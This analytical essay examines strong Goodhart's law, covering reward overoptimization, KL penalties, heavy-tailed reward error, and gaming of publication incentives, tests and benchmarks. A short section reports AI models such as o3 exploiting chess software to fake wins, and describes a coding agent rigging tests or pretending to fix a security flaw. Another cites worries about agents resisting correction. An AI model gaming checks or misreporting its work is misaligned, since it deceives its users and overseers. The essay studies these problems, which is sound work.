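For example, suppose a policy is a point (x, y) with x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + 2y ≤ 9. The proxy reward is x + y and the true reward is y. Training starts at (1, 1) and moves diagonally to the boundary at (3, 3), which raises the true reward from 1 to 3. Moving along the boundary to (9, 0) would increase the proxy from 6 to 9 but reduce the true reward to 0, below its starting value.

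To use the stopping rule, the designer sets θ to the largest angle that might separate the proxy from the true reward. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its gain on an unobstructed path. In the example, θ is 45 degrees and the threshold is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit along the diagonal and 0.45 along the boundary, so training stops at (3, 3), the best point on the path.

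However, the rule is pessimistic. If the true reward were x instead of y, the angle would still be 45 degrees and training would stop at the same point, even though continuing to (9, 0) would have tripled the true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tried this in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. The true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. They measured the drop from the peak to the end of optimization, so the 19.3% doesn't measure how often the true reward fell below the baseline.

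The percentage also depends on their choice of proxies, which ranged from close copies of the true reward to unrelated rewards, so it isn't an estimate for real AI systems. Still, full optimization of the wrong reward caused no decline in about four fifths of the experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the law's claim that the goal "will grow worse".

The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If the designer underestimates it, the result can be as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, but this takes some of the effort that the rule was meant to avoid.

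### KL penalties

The usual form of regularization in RLHF is a KL penalty. The policy maximizes its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model, where β is now the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy close to answers on which the reward model is reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had much the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. It made the score settle sooner, but didn't improve it at a given KL divergence. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

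*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the error in the reward has a heavy tail. A policy can then behave like the original model almost all the time, but very rarely give an answer that mistakenly gets an enormous reward.

Suppose the chance that the original model earns a reward above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail, or e^(−t), which is a light one. A new policy earns more than t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves like the original. This adds about 10 or more to its average reward in either case, but the KL divergence is very different:

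| Rare reward | How often it occurs | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

If the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can achieve arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so training makes it no more useful, though it doesn't make it less useful either. If the error is light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can make the policy arbitrarily useful.

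The theorem shows that such bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, and most of their samples looked approximately normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the original model but would gain only about 0.03 in reward. So the tested models don't seem to have dangerously heavy tails, though later reward models might.

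Kwa and colleagues recommend a bounded or light-tailed reward as a safeguard. Others have proposed penalizing changes in the states a policy visits instead of changes in its individual actions, but Kwa and colleagues say KL divergence has the same weakness when used this way. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked so well with imperfect rewards.

### Limits on capacity

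Sohl-Dickstein suggests limiting the number of parameters or the amount of training compute for any AI system. He also lists the opposite remedy, using the largest possible model everywhere, but warns in a footnote that this may not comfort people who worry about misaligned AI.

The experiments on reward models give little support to capping model size. Larger policies didn't overoptimize more, and larger reward models were better proxies, so capping the size of both would make the proxy worse. In the direct alignment experiments, smaller models also relied more on simple features such as length. But Gao and colleagues think their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

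Maier and colleagues give a different reason to limit optimization. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures everything its designers want. Whether further optimization is harmful depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the objective and the designers' goal, which nobody can measure without a formula for that goal. They conclude that harm is a plausible default, and that in agents able to resist correction it could lead to an irreversible loss of control. They therefore propose stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

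Their argument is strongest on irreversibility. If a model can prevent correction, its developers can't wait for the goal to decline before they stop. The argument is weaker on how likely the harm is, because an unknown tail could be harmless and the theorems they rely on cover only particular distributions. They also say that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, which makes it hard to know where to set the limit. Setting it too high would offer no protection, and setting it too low would give up useful capabilities, much as Karwowski's rule gives up reward.

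A limit on capability also needs a measure, and any such measure is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to the limit too. Sohl-Dickstein's caps limit parameters or training compute, but Hägele and colleagues found that AI models did better on a set of science questions when they had a larger budget for reasoning, which takes no extra parameters or training. A lab could therefore stay within the caps while its models became more capable by other means.

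### Cheating by language models

Language models also exploit flaws in the tasks people give them. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bondarenko and others, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which researchers told AI models to win against a chess engine. When the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

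Such examples show that models cheat, but not how much harm the cheating does or whether more training caused it. A coding agent that rigs one test but otherwise writes good software may still leave its user better off than they would be without it. If the agent only pretends to have fixed a security flaw, the user may be worse off, because they will stop looking for the flaw.

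## Research incentives and the limits of the analogy

People respond to flawed rewards too. In Sohl-Dickstein's example from research, the goal is rapid scientific progress and the proxy is a cash bonus for every publication. He expects incorrect or incremental papers, collusion between authors and reviewers, and *paper mills*, companies that fabricate papers and sell authorship to researchers. All of these exist, but it is harder to tell whether the bonuses slowed science or only made the number of papers a poor measure of its progress.

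### Cash for papers

Quan, Chen and Shu (2017), in *Publish or impoverish*, collected 168 bonus policies from 100 Chinese universities. Researchers could earn between $30 and $165,000 for a paper in a journal listed by Web of Science, a citation database. The physics department at Nanjing University began paying such bonuses around 1990, at $25 a paper. China's output in these journals rose from 13,134 papers in 1995 to 232,070 in 2013, but its research spending grew even faster, from $5.2 billion to $178 billion. Quan and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the spending.

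Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan studied how cash bonuses affected submissions to the journal *Science* between 2000 and 2009. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are cash bonuses the right incentive for science authors* (2011), they found that bonuses led researchers to submit more papers but had no effect on their success in publishing them.

Turkey's research council began paying authors in 1993, and by 2015 it paid up to about $3,000 a paper. Tonta and Akbulut (2019), in *Does Monetary Support Increase Citation Impact of Scholarly Papers?*, sampled 4,521 Turkish papers from 2006 to 2015 and found that paid and unpaid papers received about the same number of citations. The hope of a bonus may have influenced the unpaid papers too, so this comparison doesn't settle how the scheme affected Turkish research as a whole. Tonta's earlier analysis of 390,000 papers suggests that the scheme didn't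 increase the number of papers published. The scheme also wasted money. In 2015, more than 80% of the payments for anthropology went to papers in one predatory journal, one with little or no quality control, and most of the Turkish papers in it had nothing to do with anthropology.

*A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, published in 2023, cites a study of Romania in which payments raised output but not impact. The results look worse in South Africa, which pays the same amount for a paper in any accredited journal, regardless of the journal's quality. Tonta and Akbulut report that the country's output almost doubled between 2004 and 2010 while citations per paper fell steadily, and that papers in predatory journals increased 140 times.

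But average citations per paper can fall without total citations falling. If output doubles, the total drops only if the average falls by more than half. Weak papers can lower the average without replacing any good ones. The goal is set back if researchers write quick papers instead of attempting slower, more valuable work. Critics of these schemes fear this, but citation counts can't measure the work researchers didn't attempt.

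In China, by contrast, the average citation score has risen. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) measures citations to papers with only Chinese affiliations relative to a world average of 1. Their score rose from 0.849 in 2018 to about 1.01 in 2025, while the number of papers more than doubled. Citations are a proxy too, and paper mills often cite their own products. Even so, this rise would be surprising if decades of bonuses had ruined Chinese research.

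### China's change of policy

The strongest case that publication incentives do direct harm comes from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Shu, Liu and Larivière (2022), in *China's Research Evaluation Reform*, write that local health workers learned of human-to-human transmission from a paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* rather than from the colleagues who had discovered it. The public accused the researchers of delaying control of the outbreak. If the accusation was fair, the pursuit of publications hindered disease control, which is one of the purposes of research.

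In February 2020 two Chinese ministries ordered institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers. Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020) reports that they also prohibited hiring or promoting researchers based solely on their paper or citation counts. Shu and colleagues saw no immediate change in publishing habits. Chinese researchers published a record 590,649 papers in Web of Science journals that year, though many of these must have been under way before the order.

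Some universities got around the ban by giving each paper a score and converting the scores into salary at the end of the year. Sixteen provinces issued their own versions of the policy, but none proposed another way to evaluate research.

### Paper mills

Much gaming of research measures involves real papers, even if they are weak. *Quantitative research assessment* distinguishes this kind of gaming from paper mills' sale of fabricated papers.

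Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, found signs of the collusion that Sohl-Dickstein describes. They flagged 45 editors at the journal *PLOS ONE*, mostly for accepting more papers that were later called into question than chance would explain. These editors made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of those it later retracted. Twenty-five of them had also written papers that the journal retracted.

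The same researchers calculated that the number of suspicious papers published each year doubles every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all papers, according to The New York Times (2025). At those rates, the suspicious share doubles about every 20 months and would grow from 1% to 100% in roughly 11 years, so the trend will have to slow before then.

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill papers and an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model flagged 9.87% of 2.6 million cancer papers, including 36% of those from China. A flag means that the text resembles a paper mill's work, and the researchers stress that it doesn't prove misconduct.

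According to Future Campus' *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research*, the share of papers flagged each year rose from 1% around 2000 to 15% in the 2020s. Paper mills were first reported in the 2010s, so most of the early flags are probably false alarms. Since those flags were so few, the model seems to rarely flag genuine papers from around 2000. It may make more mistakes with recent papers if honest authors now write differently.

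These figures show that a growing part of the literature may be worthless, but not that science discovers less than it would have without the incentives. A fake paper that nobody reads wastes little beyond the reviewers' time, while one that leads a laboratory to pursue a false result can waste years of work. To show that discovery has fallen below that baseline, someone would have to weigh such losses against the genuine research that the incentives encouraged.

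### School tests and AI benchmarks

School testing is easier to check because the United States also gives a sample of pupils the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test that has no consequences for their schools. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein et al., 2000) found that scores on the state's high-stakes test had risen much more than Texas pupils' NAEP scores.

*The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) estimates that by 2007 the federal law, which attached consequences to schools' test results, had raised fourth-graders' NAEP mathematics scores by about 0.23 standard deviations. It found no evidence of a gain in reading. The high-stakes scores therefore exaggerated the improvement, but the skills they were meant to measure did not get worse. Schools may still have neglected other subjects.

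AI researchers also compete on tests. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) made a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had competed on for years. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new pictures, which may only mean that those pictures were slightly harder. The ranking hardly changed, so models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one. This is an early counterexample to the strong version of Goodhart's law, because years of optimizing for one test had continued to improve the goal.

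*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticized Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. Some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Picking the highest of 27 noisy scores exaggerates how good a model is, but doesn't make the model worse.

In February 2026 OpenAI judged that SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, was no longer useful, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. This is an example of the ordinary Goodhart's law, because the test became a worse measure of programming ability but there was no sign that the models had become worse at programming.

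*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), a statement by 25 Fields Medal winners, comes closer to Sohl-Dickstein's claim. The medallists argue that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for understanding. They say that the goal suffers, but as a judgement, not a measurement. Recht and colleagues wrote their criticism three years before Sohl-Dickstein's post, and the other three criticisms have no known connection with it.

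### The candidate lottery

How strongly Sohl-Dickstein's 1/(k + rank) lottery favours the best candidates depends on the size of the field. With k, the rough number of top-tier candidates, fixed at 10, the figures for the first offer are:

| Candidates | Chance that it goes to one of the top ten | The same chance in a blind draw | Average rank of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28% | 10% | 32 |
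| 1,000 | 15% | 1% | 209 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 1,448 |

As the field grows, the rule becomes less likely to pick one of the top ten, because k stays fixed at ten, although its advantage over a blind draw increases. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates are top-tier and k is raised to 100, the rule has a 29% chance of picking one of them, about the same as its chance of picking one of the top ten in a field of 100.

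Research funders have tried a more cautious design, the *partial lottery*. Reviewers reject the weak proposals and sometimes fund the best ones outright, and a lottery then selects from the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced one in 2013 for its Explorer Grants. Liu and colleagues surveyed applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted a lottery for these grants and 25% opposed it. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how much time they spent on their applications.

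That is discouraging for Sohl-Dickstein, who hoped a lottery would save applicants from endlessly polishing their proposals, but the survey isn't a fair test of his version. A partial lottery still has a cut-off, so a small improvement can lift a proposal from no chance to an equal chance in the draw, which can't happen under his rule. The survey also doesn't show whether either design would fund better research.

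### Deadlines and early stopping

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests leaving little time between a call for proposals and the deadline, so that researchers don't put a lot of effort into writing them. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert et al., 2013) gives some support for this. Australian researchers spent an average of 34 working days on a proposal, and those who spent longer were no more likely to get funding.

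However, this only partly resembles early stopping. A funder who sets a two-week deadline has nothing like validation data and stops everyone at the same time, without checking whether more work would improve the research. Short notice also favours applicants who already have a finished proposal or a university office to help them write one.

Deadlines can make work worse. Semafor's *Chinese scientists admit to faking research over institutional pressure* describes a 2023 study of the British system that ties funding to research performance. Papers published just before an evaluation deadline appeared in lower-impact journals and received fewer citations. But British researchers know about these deadlines well in advance, so the result is better evidence about rushing to meet a target than about short calls for proposals.

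A funding lottery could supply part of the missing check. Since it sometimes funds low-ranked proposals, the funder can compare their results with those of high-ranked ones. If both groups do equally well, the extra polishing that separated the proposals was probably useless. The comparison would take years, and the funder would have to judge the results by something better than the number of papers.

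### When people game the measure

In a Hacker News discussion of the post in September 2024, the user refibrillator praised Sohl-Dickstein's intuition for optimization and urged readers to look past quibbles about definitions. Another user, t_mann, thought the post had missed a more important problem than imperfect measurement, which is that people "will actively seek to exploit any control system". On this view, regularization and early stopping address the problem indirectly at best, and may give people new rules to exploit.

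Manheim and Garrabrant treat such cases as a separate category, *adversarial* Goodhart. In one of their models, a regulator scores options by its goal plus an error X and picks those with high scores. An agent who knows this and has a goal G looks for options where G × X is high. The regulator still tends to pick options with a high X, but these are now the ones that suit the agent.

This can leave the regulator worse off than the baseline if the two want opposite things. Suppose that a proposal's merit is +1 or −1, and that reviewers mistakenly add 2 points for fashionable language and subtract 2 for plain language. If style is unrelated to merit, the highest score is 3 and only good proposals reach it. But if cheats write all the bad proposals in fashionable language while honest researchers write plainly, the bad ones score 1 and the good ones −1. Reviewers who pick the highest scores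 will choose only bad proposals, and would do better to pick at random. If they added or subtracted only half a point for style, the good proposals would still score higher.

A training set can't react like this, since a photograph of a frog doesn't change when a classifier learns to exploit a smudge on it. In the classic story of people who do react, the British in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and ended up with more cobras than before.

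On Hacker News, the user layer8 replied that people can exploit a control system only because it's an imperfect proxy for what its designers want. Edman274 added that an AI agent with the same reward would breed cobras too, but we'd blame the AI's behaviour on the reward and the people's on bad character. Both points are fair and support Sohl-Dickstein's comparison between people and AI systems. But they don't show that a remedy that works on a fixed set of photographs will also work on people who can study it.

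Some of the remedies may still help. Pupils can't cram the night before a surprise quiz. Paper mills sometimes submit the same manuscript to several journals until one accepts it, and a submission fee would make this more expensive without requiring journals to identify the fakes. At $50 a submission, a mill that succeeds once in 20 attempts would pay $1,000 per published paper, while an author who succeeds half the time would pay $100.

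However, a fee deters cheats only if they pay it themselves. Shu and colleagues estimate that publication fees for Chinese institutions' open-access papers totaled about $165 million in 2018, or $1,850 per paper. Authors could often get reimbursed by their institutions, and the fees gave publishers a reason to accept more papers.

Randomness has a similar weakness, because people can try again. If journals' decisions were so noisy that a worthless paper had a 10% chance of acceptance at each one, a paper mill that sent it to 20 journals would have an 88% chance of placing it somewhere. Cheats can also find new routes when someone closes a loophole. Richardson and colleagues describe an organization that guaranteed publication in a changing list of journals, and found that such organizations could evade the databases' practice of dropping suspect journals.

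Singer (2025) warns in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing another fraudulent paper is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. The same would be true of applications to Sohl-Dickstein's lottery. Suppose someone adds 900 machine-written applications to a lottery with 100 genuine candidates and k = 10. Even if reviewers rank every fake below every genuine candidate, the fakes together have a 48% chance of the first offer. The lottery would therefore need an entry fee or a minimum standard, and applicants could learn to game the standard.
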